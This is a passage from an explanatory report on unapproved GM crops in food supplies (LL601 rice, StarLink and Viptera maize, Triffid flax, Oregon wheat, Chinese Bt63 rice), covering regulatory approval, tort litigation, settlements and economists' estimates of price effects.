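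The scientific case relied on LL601's similarity to LL06 and LL62, which contain the same gene, controlled by the same genetic switch, and produce the same protein, PAT. APHIS, which handled the application for USDA, had reviewed 26 other events that make PAT. Field trials had found no difference between LL601 and ordinary Cocodrie in disease resistance, seed dormancy or other traits that could make the plant a pest. To judge the environmental effects, APHIS assumed that farmers might grow LL601 widely, which would cause far greater exposure than the traces in Cheniere.

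Opponents replied that having a similar gene did not make LL601 a similar event. The developers had used a different rice variety and a bacterium to insert the DNA, whereas they had inserted it directly to make LL06 and LL62. The sequence that marks the end of the gene was also different. LL601 may also contain part of a second copy of the genetic switch elsewhere in its DNA, where it could affect one of the plant's own genes. APHIS accepted that this was possible but considered it unlikely, and pointed out that the plants showed no sign of it.

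The three events share a gene and the promoter that switches it on, so Greenpeace overstated the case when it wrote that they had only their maker and their resistance to glufosinate in common. Its point about missing data was stronger. EFSA examined Bayer's dossier and found no full molecular description of LL601 and only summary data on the composition of the grain. Because the evidence was incomplete, EFSA said it was "not possible to conclude on the safety" of LL601 itself. It did not find that LL601 was harmful.

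APHIS and EFSA also assessed different things, since APHIS may consider only whether a plant could act as a pest. The FDA had judged LL601 safe in the food supply, but Bayer had not put the rice through the agency's full voluntary consultation. The United States therefore approved LL601 without the complete food assessment that EFSA would have expected for a product on sale.

APHIS received 15,871 public comments, of which only 354 supported approval. Two campaign groups had organised 15,296 nearly identical letters against it. Without those letters, supporters outnumbered opponents by 354 to about 220. The supporters included growers, millers and academics. APHIS said that it did not count opinions and decided on scientific data alone.

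Many on both sides cared most about trade. Supporters hoped approval would calm the market, while opponents feared it would drive buyers away. APHIS replied that the law did not allow it to consider either effect.

Critics also argued that approving a crop after it had escaped would shield the company, and they asked APHIS to wait for the investigation. APHIS refused, saying that the approval was not retroactive and that Bayer remained liable for any earlier violation. This was correct in law, and when USDA later took no action, it cited missing evidence, not the approval. But the critics' worry about incentives was reasonable, because a company has less reason to guard its field trials if it can get quick approval once its crop is in the food supply. Bayer gained little from the approval because it had no plans to sell LL601.

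The approval could not reopen foreign markets because it applied only in the United States. Greenpeace knew of no application for LL601 anywhere else, and a 2008 list compiled by GAO shows no foreign approval. LL62 was likewise still illegal in the EU when France detected it in American rice in October 2006, although it had been legal to grow in the United States since 1999 and Bayer had applied for EU approval in 2004.

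The approval did not bring Cheniere back in the United States either. USDA and Bayer both supported the industry's plan to keep the variety out of the fields in 2007, even though farmers could legally grow LL601 itself by then.

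## Who paid: lawsuits and market losses

Private lawsuits over unapproved crops have cost developers far more than government fines. This is despite American law making it hard for farmers to sue a company they have no contract with over a fall in prices. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay rice farmers up to $750 million. Syngenta later paid about $1.5 billion over Viptera, a maize that was legal in the United States.

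### The economic loss rule

The legal obstacle is the economic loss rule in tort, the part of the law that lets people sue over harm even if they have no contract with whoever caused it. If a careless act damages someone's property, the owner can sue for the damage and often for the resulting loss of income, but people who lose only money usually cannot sue. Garrison, a lawyer whose firm represented rice farmers, writes in his guide *Understanding the Essentials of Agricultural Market Loss Litigation* that the rule's name covers several separate limits on such claims.

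Courts apply the rule in two main situations. The first involves someone who buys a faulty product. A business may lose profits while its faulty delivery truck is off the road, but it could have negotiated a warranty, so courts leave the matter to contract law. In the second, the parties are strangers. If a builder's mistake closes a bridge, every shop on the far side loses customers, and everyone who used the bridge is slightly worse off. Courts reject such claims partly because there would be no limit to the number of people who could sue.

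Maize farmers who had not grown StarLink faced this rule when they sued Aventis and Garst, a company that sold StarLink seed. They said contamination had raised their costs and lowered the price of their crop. The companies asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois to dismiss the case. In *In Re StarLink Corn Products Liability Litigation* (2002), Judge Moran considered four ways StarLink could have entered the food supply and decided which would support a claim.

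| Route | Could the farmer sue? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The farmer unknowingly bought seed containing Cry9C | No | The farmer could have negotiated protection from the seed seller |
| Pollen drifted from a neighbour's StarLink | Yes | The pollen damaged the farmer's own crop |
| StarLink got into the farmer's harvest in transport or storage | Yes | The mixing damaged grain that the farmer still owned |
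| A food manufacturer mixed the maize after buying it | No | The farmer no longer owned the grain |

The ruling quotes an example that helps explain why seed and pollen are treated differently. If a fire alarm fails to ring and the building burns down, the law treats the loss as economic, because the alarm merely failed to work. If a short circuit in the alarm starts the fire, the alarm has damaged other property. Impure seed is like the alarm that fails to ring, since the farmer did not get what he paid for. Pollen from a neighbouring farm is like the short circuit, because it spoils a crop that would otherwise have been sound.

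Farmers could not recover for lower market prices or for tests that buyers demanded unless there was physical damage, in which case the fall in price could be used to measure that damage. The judge thought this avoided the problem of the closed bridge, because only farmers who grew other maize could claim and the market price of maize showed how much they had lost.

The farmers' claim that Aventis had in effect taken their property failed because they had kept their maize and sold most or all of it. They also could not argue that the 660-foot buffer was too narrow, because federal pesticide law prevents states from requiring more than an EPA-approved label does. They could, however, argue that Aventis had broken the terms of its licence. They alleged, for example, that before the 2000 season the company had told seed representatives not to bother advising growers to keep StarLink separate,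 because it expected the EPA to approve the maize for food.

The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he assumed the farmers' allegations were true. At trial, each farmer would have had to prove damage to his own maize. That would have been difficult for anyone who had already sold the crop to an elevator, where it went into a shared bin.

### The StarLink settlements

The farmers' case never reached that point. Schmitz, Schmitz and Moss (2004), in *Two Approaches to Measuring the Economic Impact of StarLink Corn*, report that the companies settled with growers of non-StarLink maize for $110 million in February 2003. Farmers with contaminated crops, fields or equipment could claim for lost value, transport and storage, and others could claim for the general fall in maize prices. The settlement therefore paid some farmers for a loss that the judge had said they could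 not recover unless their own crops were damaged.

Payments to each farmer were small. Schmitz and colleagues put property claims at $10 million and legal fees at about $44 million, which would leave about $56 million to compensate for the fall in prices. The US harvest was nearly 10 billion bushels, so even $100 million would have been only about one cent a bushel.

In March 2002 a federal judge approved a $9 million settlement for consumers who said StarLink had made them ill, although the CDC's blood tests had by then found no evidence of an allergy to Cry9C. Taco Bell's franchisees had lost customers even though the recalled shells were sold in grocery stores, and in 2001 they settled with suppliers for a reported $60 million.

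Aventis also paid many claims without a lawsuit, through the buy-back and an agreement with 17 state attorneys general to compensate grain elevators. It told the Illinois court that these payments would fully cover any farmer whose crop was damaged. The farmers disagreed, and the judge left the question open.

### How economists isolate a price effect

To find out how much StarLink cost farmers, economists have to estimate what maize would have sold for without it. Comparing prices before and after the news is unreliable, because harvests and export demand change at the same time. A full model of supply and demand would have to describe food, feed and foreign buyers separately, and a mistake in it could look like an effect of StarLink.

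Carter and Smith (2006), in *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare*, used the price of sorghum instead. American farmers grow sorghum mainly for animal feed, so it is a close substitute for maize, and it had no GM varieties. A change in the demand for feed moves both prices together and leaves their ratio much the same. In its simplest form the method is

log(price of maize ÷ price of sorghum) = μ + *u*

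where μ is the long-run average and *u* is a temporary deviation from it. If μ shifts and stays at its new level, something has permanently changed the value of one grain relative to the other.

Carter and Smith first checked that the log ratio of maize to sorghum prices had been stable. In daily prices from 1989 to 1999, it kept returning to an average of about −0.09. They then searched the full price series for a lasting shift, using a statistical test that did not take the date of the StarLink news as an input, and found one at 17 July 2000. Within two weeks the log ratio had dropped to −0.24, which means maize had lost about 15% of its value relative to sorghum.

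Because a falling ratio does not show which price moved, Carter and Smith built a forecasting model from pre-2000 prices and used it to predict both prices for the six weeks after 17 July. Maize sold for 6.8% less than predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2% to 9.4%. Sorghum sold for about 8% more than predicted, so sorghum growers gained while maize growers lost. The ratio stayed low until December 2001, and they concluded that StarLink had depressed maize prices for at least a year.

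A more conventional method, with American share prices as the benchmark, gave a similar fall of 6.0%, but its confidence interval ran from a fall of 12.5% to a rise of 2.7%. Using sorghum mainly made the estimate more precise.

The timing is the weakest part of the argument, because the shift came two months before the *Washington Post* story. Carter and Smith suggest that grain traders already knew about the problem. Japan had been testing for StarLink since April 2000 and had found it in 20 of 30 feed shipments by September. The story had little effect. Maize in central Illinois was $1.54 a bushel on the day it appeared, $1.51 the next day and $1.60 by the end of the week.

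Traders could plausibly have known about StarLink early, but that does not explain why the sorghum price moved first. It jumped by 8% over two days, and maize fell only the following week. A sudden shortage of sorghum would have changed the ratio of the two prices in the same direction. The method gives convincing evidence that the ratio changed, but only circumstantial evidence that StarLink caused the change.

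### Other estimates, and the role of subsidies

Maize earned American farmers about $17 billion a year, so a 6.8% fall would come to nearly $1.2 billion, more than ten times the farmers' settlement. Schmitz and colleagues found much smaller losses because they took farm subsidies into account. At the time, the government guaranteed farmers a minimum price, called the loan rate, and paid the difference when the market price fell below it.

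In late October 2000, for example, the market price averaged 17 cents below the guaranteed price. If StarLink had lowered the market price by 10 cents, farmers would have received the same total, and taxpayers would have paid the extra 10 cents. By late January the gap was only 6 cents, so farmers would have borne about 4 cents of a 10-cent fall.

Schmitz and colleagues assumed in one of their two models that keeping StarLink out of food and Japanese feed cost the grain trade 19.75 cents a bushel. In that model, this cost lowered the general price of maize by about 10 cents, or 5%. Farmers would have lost $964 million without subsidies, but lost $288 million with them. With cheaper segregation and more flexible demand, the loss after subsidies was as low as $26 million.

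The other model assumed that StarLink caused all of an 8% drop in Japanese purchases. It gave a loss of $395 million to $491 million before subsidies and $48 million to $78 million after them. The $110 million settlement is within the first model's range for losses after subsidies and above the second's, so it may have covered much of what farmers lost overall. It was far too small to cover the total cost of the price fall before subsidies.

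USDA economists Lin, Price and Allen (2002) found in *StarLink* that maize containing StarLink at first sold for 7 to 12 cents a bushel less than clean maize, but the gap had almost disappeared by spring 2001. Japan's purchases of American maize for starch fell by 40% over 17 months. According to Lin and colleagues, most of the decline in exports to Japan and South Korea was due to large harvests in South America, Chinese export subsidies and increased Japanese purchases from South Africa.

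According to figures from Lin and colleagues, Japanese buyers paid $18.60 a tonne more for South African maize than for American maize in 2001, up from $1.80 more in 2000. South African maize contains more starch, which explains some of the premium, but the sudden increase suggests that many buyers were paying to avoid StarLink.

### The rice trials

Rice farmers began suing within weeks of the LL601 announcement. Some also sued Riceland, the cooperative that had alerted Bayer. By December 2006 the federal cases were before one judge, Catherine Perry in Missouri, according to Farm Progress. The litigation eventually involved more than 11,000 farmers, mills, exporters and other businesses in five states, as Claims Journal's *Bayer Pays $750 Million to Settle Rice Contamination Cases* (2011) reports.

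Farmers argued that Bayer had a duty to grow, store and dispose of its experimental rice in a way that kept it out of the commercial crop. Bayer blamed the contamination partly on the farmers and also on an act of God. Endres and Gardner thought Bayer probably blamed the farmers as a legal precaution, because a defendant who does not raise such a defence early loses it.

The economic loss rule looked like a stronger defence. Endres and Gardner pointed out that under the StarLink ruling, farmers who had bought contaminated seed would have no claim in tort. Many of the farmers whose rice contained LL601 had bought such seed, because LL601 had been in the foundation seed of the rice variety Cheniere.

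No court could try thousands of cases one by one, so Judge Perry held a few test trials, known as bellwethers, to show both sides what the remaining claims might be worth. Juries awarded $2.2 million to farmers from Missouri, $1.5 million to farmers from Arkansas and $500,000 to farmers from Louisiana, according to Gray Reed, a law firm whose lawyers took part. Bayer settled the fourth test case for $290,000 in October 2010. *Bayer Reaches 1st Settlement In Rice MDL* (Cherney, 2010) reported that this was the company's first settlement in any of the cases.

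State juries could be harsher. In Lonoke County, Arkansas, a jury awarded 15 farmers and farm businesses $5,975,605 in compensation and another $42 million in punitive damages. Bayer appealed, but the Arkansas Supreme Court (2011) upheld the award in full. It ruled that the economic loss rule did not bar the claims and struck down a state law that would have limited the punitive damages to $1 million, according to JD Journal (2011). The court did not decide Bayer's argument that the punitive award was grossly excessive, because the company had failed to raise it properly at trial, according to the Federalist Society's *Arkansas Supreme Court Clarifies Standard for Awarding Punitive Damages*.

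After farmers sued Riceland, the cooperative brought its own case against Bayer. In March 2011 an Arkansas jury awarded it about $137 million, including $125 million in punitive damages.

By the summer of 2011, farmers had won all six of their cases that had gone to a verdict, even though USDA had never established how LL601 got into Cheniere. The government needed proof of a particular violation before it could act, but a civil jury only had to find it more likely than not that Bayer and its predecessors had been careless and that this had caused the farmers' losses.

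### The $750 million settlement

In July 2011, Bayer announced a settlement open to anyone in the United States who had grown long-grain rice between 2006 and 2010, including farmers who had never sued. CropLife's *Bayer CropScience Settles Biotech Rice Litigation* puts the total at "up to $750 million", because the amount depended on the claims growers submitted. Bayer did not admit fault, and it could withdraw unless growers representing at least 85% of the long-grain acreage took part, which protected it from paying some growers while still facing many others in court. The settlement excluded the growers in the Lonoke County case, who kept their separate award.

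The settlement had three pools of money. The main one paid for lost sales in Europe, based on the number of acres planted (farmdoc daily, 2011). A farmer who had planted 500 acres in each of the five years would receive $155,000, or $310 an acre, according to Bioscience Technology's *Bayer to pay $750M in genetic rice settlement* (2011). That is $62 an acre per year. Farmers could claim more if the contamination had forced them to plant a less profitable crop.

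These payments are hard to match to changes in rice prices. In *LL601 Contamination and Its Impact on U.S. Rice Prices*, Li, Wailes and colleagues adapted the method that Carter and Smith had used for maize, replacing the price of sorghum with that of Thai rice. They compared weekly US futures prices (prices agreed now for later delivery) with a forecast based on the two years before the discovery. By 28 August 2006, ten days after the announcement, American rice was 17% below forecast. Measured from a week earlier, when prices were 3% above forecast, the fall was 14%.

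The fall did not last, and by 2 October the cumulative difference was only 0.5%. Endres and Gardner likewise found that the November contract had recovered to $9.67 per hundredweight (100 pounds) by the end of September, and that even at its lowest it was above the 2005 price. Farmers who could store their rice for a few weeks lost only the cost of storage. Many evidently stored it, because Li and colleagues found that farmers sold less than usual while prices were low.

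If the loss lasted six weeks, the settlement of $62 an acre for each of five years looks generous. An acre of American rice yields roughly 70 hundredweight, so the payment was about 90 cents per hundredweight, or 9% of the price at the end of September 2006, which would compensate farmers for a price that stayed well below normal for years.

However, the evidence of a full recovery is weaker than it looks. The forecast's margin of error grows each week. Li and colleagues' figures imply that by 2 October the 95% confidence interval ran from about 17% below the forecast to 16% above it, so a lasting fall of even 10% could have gone undetected. Europe did not buy American long-grain rice again until 2008, and the study covers only the first weeks of that gap. It also leaves out the cost of testing, cleaning the supply chain and finding new buyers.

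In *Welfare Effects of U.S. Liberty Link Rice Contamination*, Thompson, Wailes and colleagues (2015) looked at trade as well as prices and estimated that the European restrictions caused a loss of $421.3 million. Bayer's settlement was nearly 80% larger, and much of the difference was probably to avoid more jury trials. Punitive damages in Lonoke County had been seven times the compensation, and thousands of claims were still pending.

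The settlement also paid farmers the same amount per acre regardless of how much they had lost. Someone who sold rice in late August 2006 received as much per acre as a neighbour who waited until October. That was unfair to the first farmer, but it spared thousands of people from having to prove their exact losses. One of them, Matthew Davis of Almyra, Arkansas, told Insurance Journal (2011) that "everybody was in shock" when the news broke and prices plunged.

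### Viptera: liability for a legal crop

Viptera is Syngenta's trade name for maize containing MIR162, a genetic modification that makes it resistant to insects. American regulators had approved it for planting and food, so Syngenta needed no special permission to sell it and growers did not have to keep it separate from other maize. China did not approve it until December 2014, nearly five years after Syngenta applied.

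In November 2013 China began rejecting American cargoes that contained MIR162. It turned away more than 887,000 tonnes of maize, according to *Relative Impact of StarLink and MIR162* (Han and Garcia, 2015). USDA had expected the United States to ship 7 million tonnes to China that season, but by late April only 1.23 million had gone. The National Grain and Feed Association, which represents grain merchants, estimated the loss to American maize and soybean businesses at $1 billion to $2.9 billion.

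Farmers and exporters, including the grain company Cargill, sued Syngenta, saying it should not have sold Viptera so widely before China was ready to accept it. Syngenta's *Memorandum in Support of MTD* (2015) replied that farmers were complaining about prices across the whole market, not damage to their own property. It added that the economic loss rule would bar the claims even if Viptera had mixed with their maize. The reply had some force, because maize containing Viptera was legal to sell in the United States and unfit only for one foreign customer, whereas StarLink had made other maize unfit for American food.

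In its *Memorandum and Order re Mtns to dismiss*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas still declined to apply the economic loss rule and let most of the negligence claims against Syngenta continue. It later dismissed some claims that Syngenta had failed to warn properly, but again declined to apply the rule, this time under Pennsylvania law. In 2017 a Kansas jury awarded that state's farmers about $218 million. Syngenta then settled the national litigation for about $1.5 billion, twice what Bayer had agreed to pay over rice.

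The price evidence was weaker than in the StarLink case. Han and Garcia repeated the comparison of maize with sorghum and found a shift in September 2013, two months before the ban. Syngenta also argued in court that the price had dropped before the ban. Unlike in 2000, there were other obvious causes. Forecasters expected a very large maize harvest, drought had cut the sorghum crop, and the EPA was about to propose lower targets for ethanol. Han and Garcia concluded that these factors started the fall, and that the ban and China's large purchases of American sorghum then prolonged it.

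Syngenta's responsibility for China's decision is also debatable. The Chinese government had been buying grain at high prices to support its farmers, and its stores were overflowing. Han and Garcia suggest that rejecting American maize helped to use up this surplus. If they are right, American farmers were suing Syngenta partly over the effects of China's farm policy. But rejected cargoes were foreseeable, because Syngenta knew that China was a growing customer and had not approved MIR162, and that American elevators mix all ordinary maize together.

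The Viptera case shows that a company can follow every rule in its own country and still pay heavily for the harm its product does to an export market. Much of the argument in the StarLink case was about whether Aventis had broken the terms of its licence, whereas farmers suing over Viptera needed only to persuade a jury that Syngenta had been careless in releasing a legal product. However, a settlement sets no legal precedent, and another court could decide differently. If companies wait for every major importer to approve a new variety, a slow foreign regulator can keep it from American farmers for years.

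### Losses that nobody recovered

Even the largest settlements left some people out. The rice agreement did not cover growers of medium- and short-grain rice, although Japan had tested their crops too. Japanese starch makers who paid more for South African maize had no part in the StarLink settlements, and neither did American taxpayers. In the main estimate by Schmitz and colleagues, subsidies covered $676 million of the $964 million fall in farmers' revenue, but the settlement money went to the farmers.

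Some losses were also too small or too scattered to be worth claiming individually. A farmer who sold 10,000 bushels of maize at a price that StarLink had lowered by 3 cents a bushel lost $300. No lawyer would take his case on its own, but he could join a class action, in which many people with similar claims sue together. Without class actions, a developer could cause hundreds of millions of dollars in losses and pay for almost none of them.

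### How later payments affect earlier care

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois remarked that the prospect of civil liability gives a manufacturer more reason to obey its licence. Suppose, for example, that better seed handling would reduce the chance of a release by one percentage point. That precaution is worth up to $5,000 to a company if the worst outcome is a $500,000 fine, the most that USDA could impose, but up to $7.5 million if the company expects to pay $750 million for a release.

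In practice the incentive is weaker, because a company will give less weight to a payment that may never come or may come only after many years. Bayer's predecessors ran the last field trial of LL601 and Bayer settled ten years later, so the people who could have prevented the release did not have to pay for it.

A developer also pays only if someone finds the crop and traces it back, and Bayer itself identified the LL601 event. A company in that position has a financial reason not to look too closely. Small firms and universities have less to fear from a large judgment, since they cannot pay more than they own.

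Liability can also encourage companies to improve their paperwork instead of their practices. Carter and Smith recount that Iowa's attorney general investigated a mailing from Aventis to StarLink growers. After the contamination became public, the company had reportedly sent them grower agreements to sign, with letters dated six months earlier.

Bayer lost every rice farmer's case that reached a jury, even though the Louisiana test plots had been further apart than the protocol required. A developer might conclude that ordinary care offers little protection in court, and that the only safe course is to run fewer trials or to get a crop approved before testing it widely.

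Other measures do not depend on the threat of a lawsuit. Endres and Gardner proposed that developers submit a detection test for every variety before growing it in the field, and that foundation seed be checked regularly. They noted that the American Soybean Association already had agreements with seed breeders to keep varieties without export approval out of the general supply. In March 2001, almost two years before the farmers' settlement, the EPA addressed the cause of the StarLink case directly by announcing that it would no longer consider licensing GM crops for feed alone.

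## Three later cases: Canadian flax, American wheat and Chinese rice

StarLink, Bt10 and LL601 each belonged to a large company that could pay to remove it, but not all later cases involved such a company. Canada spent about five years clearing its seed supply of a genetically modified flax bred at a public university. Glyphosate-tolerant wheat has appeared several times in North America since 2013, but only as stray plants, and tests have not found it in commercial grain. European inspectors were still turning back Chinese products containing GM rice in March 2026, nearly 20 years after the first discovery.

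### Triffid: a flax that Canada had already withdrawn

Farmers grow flax, or linseed, for its oily seed, which is used in bread, cattle feed, paint and linoleum. Some herbicides stay in the soil and harm the next crop. The Crop Development Centre at the University of Saskatchewan developed CDC Triffid, a GM flax also known as FP967, to tolerate residues of two such herbicides. The plant also had a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin, according to *CDC-FLØØ1-2*, an entry in the Biosafety Clearing-House's international register of GM organisms.

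Canadian regulators approved Triffid flax in the 1990s. Health Canada's *Novel food information* reports that Triffid's level of cyanide-releasing compounds was similar to that of NorLin, an unmodified variety, and within the normal range for Canadian flax. But the EU had not approved it, and farmers feared losing their best customer. They lobbied for the variety's withdrawal, according to a newspaper article copied in GMWatch's *Illegal GM flax creating havoc in Canada*, and Canada deregistered it in 2001. Deregistration made it illegal to sell Triffid as seed but did not reverse the food approval, so Canadian inspectors had no food-safety reason to look for it.

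In the summer of 2009, European tests on flax found NPTII, the gene for kanamycin resistance. Many GM plants contain NPTII, so finding it did not identify the event. On 8 September Germany reported through the EU's food alert system that a company had found Triffid while checking its cereal and bakery products, according to Grainews' *Deregistered Canadian GM flax pops up in Europe* (2009). The Western Producer (2009) reported that the flax had come from Canada through Belgium. The state of Baden-Württemberg then found traces in 16 of 41 samples, but its ministry did not consider the flax dangerous to eat, according to ISAAA's *Unapproved GM Linseed Found in Germany* (2009). By 7 October the alert system listed 11 confirmed or suspected cases, according to Country Guide's *More Triffid flax found, suspected overseas* (2009).

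Triffid was easier to identify than Bt10 because it was the only GM flax that had ever been approved. FoodChain ID's *GM Flax FP967 (CDC Triffid) Test Now Available* describes a construct-specific PCR test that detects Triffid and no other commercial GM crop. Laboratories could therefore identify Triffid without an event-specific test.

Europe had been buying about 70% of the 800,000 tonnes of flax that Prairie farmers grew each year, and prices fell by a third within weeks, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Achtung Gen-food!*.

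The Manitoba Co-operator reported that people in the industry first suspected that GM canola had got into the flax, and then that someone had cleaned out an old bin of Triffid seed. Another possible source was Triffid's developer, Alan McHughen. He had given away small packets of the seed early in the decade, according to press extracts that GMWatch reproduced, though he told The Western Producer that the find surprised him.

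Seed tests pointed to a source closer to the start of the supply chain. Commercial seed of other varieties from the Crop Development Centre contained low levels of Triffid, according to Top Crop Manager's *Growers urged to use re-constituted Certified flax seed in 2014*. In 2010 tests found it even in breeder seed, the small stock from which all later generations of a variety descend. A forgotten bin or a few gift packets could explain an isolated contaminated load, but are unlikely to explain traces in breeder seed. A mix-up or accidental cross at the centre, whose breeding programme had included both Triffid and the other varieties, fits the evidence better. As with LL601, nobody has established exactly when or how the contamination happened.

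### Rebuilding flax from clean seed

In October 2009 Canada and the European Commission agreed on a testing protocol. Handlers tested flax on delivery from the farm, in railcars and at the port. They treated any lot with more than 0.01% Triffid as unfit for Europe, although the EU's legal limit remained zero.

Such tests can protect a cargo, but they are less effective at ridding seed stocks of Triffid. A flax seed weighs about 6 milligrams, so 60 grams contain some 10,000 seeds. If one seed in 10,000 is Triffid, a laboratory that tests 60 grams has a 37% chance of drawing none, and testing four such portions reduces that chance to 2%. At half that level of Triffid, four portions would still miss it about one time in seven. A farmer who sowed a hectare with 40 kilograms of seed at this lower level would plant more than 300 Triffid seeds. The harvest would contain about the same proportion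 of Triffid as the seed, because in soil without herbicide residues Triffid has no advantage over other flax, but nothing removes it.

The Flax Council of Canada's *Rebooting Canada's Flax Industry* describes the same problem. Testing had reduced the frequency and amount of Triffid, but the council said the level would not reach zero unless the whole industry used seed from a Triffid-free source. Breeders therefore "reconstituted" the main varieties by selecting plants that tested negative and multiplying new breeder seed from them. Top Crop Manager reported that the industry urged growers to switch to certified seed from these new stocks in 2014.

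American rice growers had taken a similar approach to LL601 within months by barring one contaminated variety. Canada took longer because several varieties contained Triffid, and their breeder seed had to be grown for several generations before there was enough to sell. Many flax growers also save seed from their own harvest, so old seed could remain in use long after clean seed was available.

The trade recovered only in part. A grower told the Manitoba Co-operator that flax for food remained shut out of Europe, while flax for animal feed and industrial oil continued to sell. In October 2012 the industry was still recovering, according to Country Guide's *Flax sector slowly recovers from Day of the Triffids* (2012). A copy of that story in GMWatch's *Canada's flaxseed industry still badly hurt by GM contamination* adds that expected tonnage was 44% below the 2009 total. The Flax Council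 also blamed bad weather for the drop in exports and planting, so Triffid cannot explain all of this decline.

The total cost depends mainly on how long the discovery kept prices down. Each C$10-a-tonne fall in the price of an 800,000-tonne crop costs growers C$8 million, not counting tests and new seed. Farmers had no developer like Bayer to pay them for the loss. Triffid came from a public university that had withdrawn it at the industry's request, and the industry worked with the federal agriculture department on the clean-up.

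Grainews' *Flax industry nearing pre-Triffid state* reports that the head of the Flax Council later said the industry was putting the Triffid affair behind it and that planting was returning to about two million acres. Inf'OGM's *2024, another year contaminated by illegal GMOs* is consistent with this, listing no Canadian flax among the EU's alerts about unauthorised GM products from 2021 to 2024. The only GM flax it lists for those years came from Russia, in 2024. Inf'OGM does not name the event, but it is most likely Triffid, the only GM flax ever approved for sale. If so, clean breeder seed in Saskatchewan could not have removed it, because the contaminated seed had already left Canada.

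### Wheat that survived the weedkiller

In spring 2013 an Oregon farmer sprayed glyphosate, a common weedkiller, on a field left unplanted that year, and some wheat plants survived. Scientists at Oregon State University tested samples and found that the plants were genetically modified. USDA confirmed the result and announced on 29 May that they contained a modification developed by Monsanto, the American company that also sold glyphosate under the name Roundup.

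Monsanto had tested glyphosate-tolerant wheat in 16 states between 1998 and 2005. The FDA had raised no food safety concerns, but the company gave up its plans to sell the wheat in 2004, largely because growers feared that foreign customers would refuse it. Its last trials in Oregon had ended in 2001, 12 years before the farmer noticed the plants. More finds followed:

| Find | Where the plants grew | Known link to a field trial |
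|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2013 | Unplanted field on a farm | Trials in the state until 2001, none known on the farm |
| Montana, 2014 | University research centre at Huntley | Trials at the centre from 2000 to 2003 |
| Washington, 2016 | Unplanted field (22 plants) | Trials of the event in the region from 1998 to 2000 |
| Alberta, 2017 | Beside an access road | Nearest known trial of the event about 300 km away |
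| Washington, 2019 | Unplanted field | Two Monsanto events from earlier trials |

In several of these cases, spraying glyphosate served as the test. A laboratory can examine only a sample of a harvest, but spraying tests every growing plant in a field, and a few green survivors on bare ground are easy to see. But spraying works only if someone looks at the field afterwards, and it cannot detect GM kernels in a grain bin. A plant may also survive because the sprayer missed it, so a laboratory still has to confirm the result.

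The Montana find is the easiest of the five to explain because the plants grew where Monsanto and Montana State University had run trials. APHIS confirmed that the plants tolerated glyphosate, and it sent Monsanto and the university warning letters for failing to meet field trial standards. Wheat seed rarely survives in soil for more than a few years, so the plants had probably been reseeding themselves for much of the 11 years since the last trial.

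The Oregon plants were harder to explain. USDA investigators interviewed 291 people, including growers, grain handlers and researchers, and tested more than 100 samples. They found no GM wheat in the farmer's harvest or in the seed the farmer had bought. The plants were genetically varied, more like material from a breeding programme than a single commercial variety, which makes contaminated commercial seed an unlikely source. Monsanto suggested sabotage, but USDA reported no proof of it. When the department closed the case in September 2014, it said it could not determine how the wheat got there and that the find appeared to be isolated.

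Canadian officials faced a similar puzzle in Alberta after a contractor sprayed an access road in 2017 and noticed that some wheat survived. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency identified a Monsanto event in the wheat but found that the wheat itself matched no variety registered in Canada. Officials therefore knew who had made the event but not how it had reached the roadside.

### Testing the grain and reopening the market

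Exporters urgently needed to know whether any of this wheat had reached the grain supply. After the Oregon find, Monsanto said it had tested more than 30,000 seed samples from Oregon and Washington without finding any. In Washington in 2016, USDA held the affected farmer's whole harvest and tested it, with negative results. Canadian tests of commercial grain and seed after the Alberta find were also negative. These tests could have missed very small amounts, but they showed no sign of the widespread low-level mixing that had made StarLink and LL601 so hard to remove.

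Japan still cancelled a planned purchase of about 25,000 tonnes of western white wheat, the class grown in the region, the day after the Oregon announcement. The Japanese government buys most of the country's imported wheat through tenders, so it could stop purchases without waiting for private importers. South Korean millers suspended purchases while their government tested American wheat and flour. It found no GM wheat. Korean buyers returned in early July and Japan around the beginning of August. Both countries also suspended trade in Canadian wheat in June 2018, after the Alberta announcement. South Korea resumed within two weeks and Japan after five.

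These interruptions lasted weeks, whereas American long-grain rice lost the European market for years. One reason is that Monsanto still existed, had records of its events and could give governments a specific test. Importers could use it to check cargoes for the event itself, and they repeatedly found none. Japan had also limited its 2013 suspension to one class of American wheat, so its millers could keep importing other kinds.

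Farmers could also sue Monsanto, which agreed in November 2014 to pay about $2.4 million to settle claims over the Oregon find, without admitting fault. The sum was understandably small compared with Bayer's $750 million for rice, because the market had reopened in two months and nobody had found the modified wheat in a commercial harvest.

The source of the plants was harder to find. USDA had destroyed the trial seed in its own store before the Oregon discovery, but nobody had a list of every place where a few kernels might have fallen or where someone might have kept a packet. Removing the plants at one site did not remove seed elsewhere, as the 2016 and 2019 finds showed. From 2016 USDA required a full permit for every GM wheat trial, where it had previously accepted a simpler notification. That could prevent new escapes but not trace old ones. Officials can reasonably say that the wheat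 was absent from the grain they tested, but they cannot rule out more plants appearing.

### Chinese rice at the European border

Bt63 is a rice that makes an insecticidal protein from the same soil bacterium as StarLink's. Scientists at Huazhong Agricultural University in Wuhan developed it to resist stem-boring caterpillars. In 2005 Greenpeace reported that farmers in the surrounding province of Hubei were already growing GM rice that China had not approved for sale. In September 2006 Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth found Bt63 in rice products on sale in Britain, France and Germany.

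The EU first relied on China to control its exports, but alerts continued. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 3 April 2008* (2008) then required importers, as an emergency measure, to have a laboratory report showing that a consignment contained no Bt63. A product free of Bt63 could still contain a different GM rice, and European laboratories later found two others, Kefeng 6 and KMD1.

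In response, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 22 December 2011* (2011) replaced the rule for one event with measures covering any unauthorised GM rice in rice products from China. Importers must notify the authorities before a consignment arrives, and all EU countries sample and analyse products using the same procedure, according to EU Monitor's *Uitvoeringsbesluit 2011/884*. Laboratories screen for common GM elements and the insect-resistance gene, so they can reject a product without identifying the event.

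The European Commission's *Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF) Report* (2026) includes 11 rejections of Chinese products containing GM rice between late August 2024 and 20 April 2026:

| Alert number | Date | Rejected by | Product | Finding | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024.6379 | 22 August 2024 | Netherlands | Rice noodles | Cry1Ab/Ac | Not serious |
| 2024.6466 | 27 August 2024 | Netherlands | Organic rice noodles | T-NOS | Not serious |
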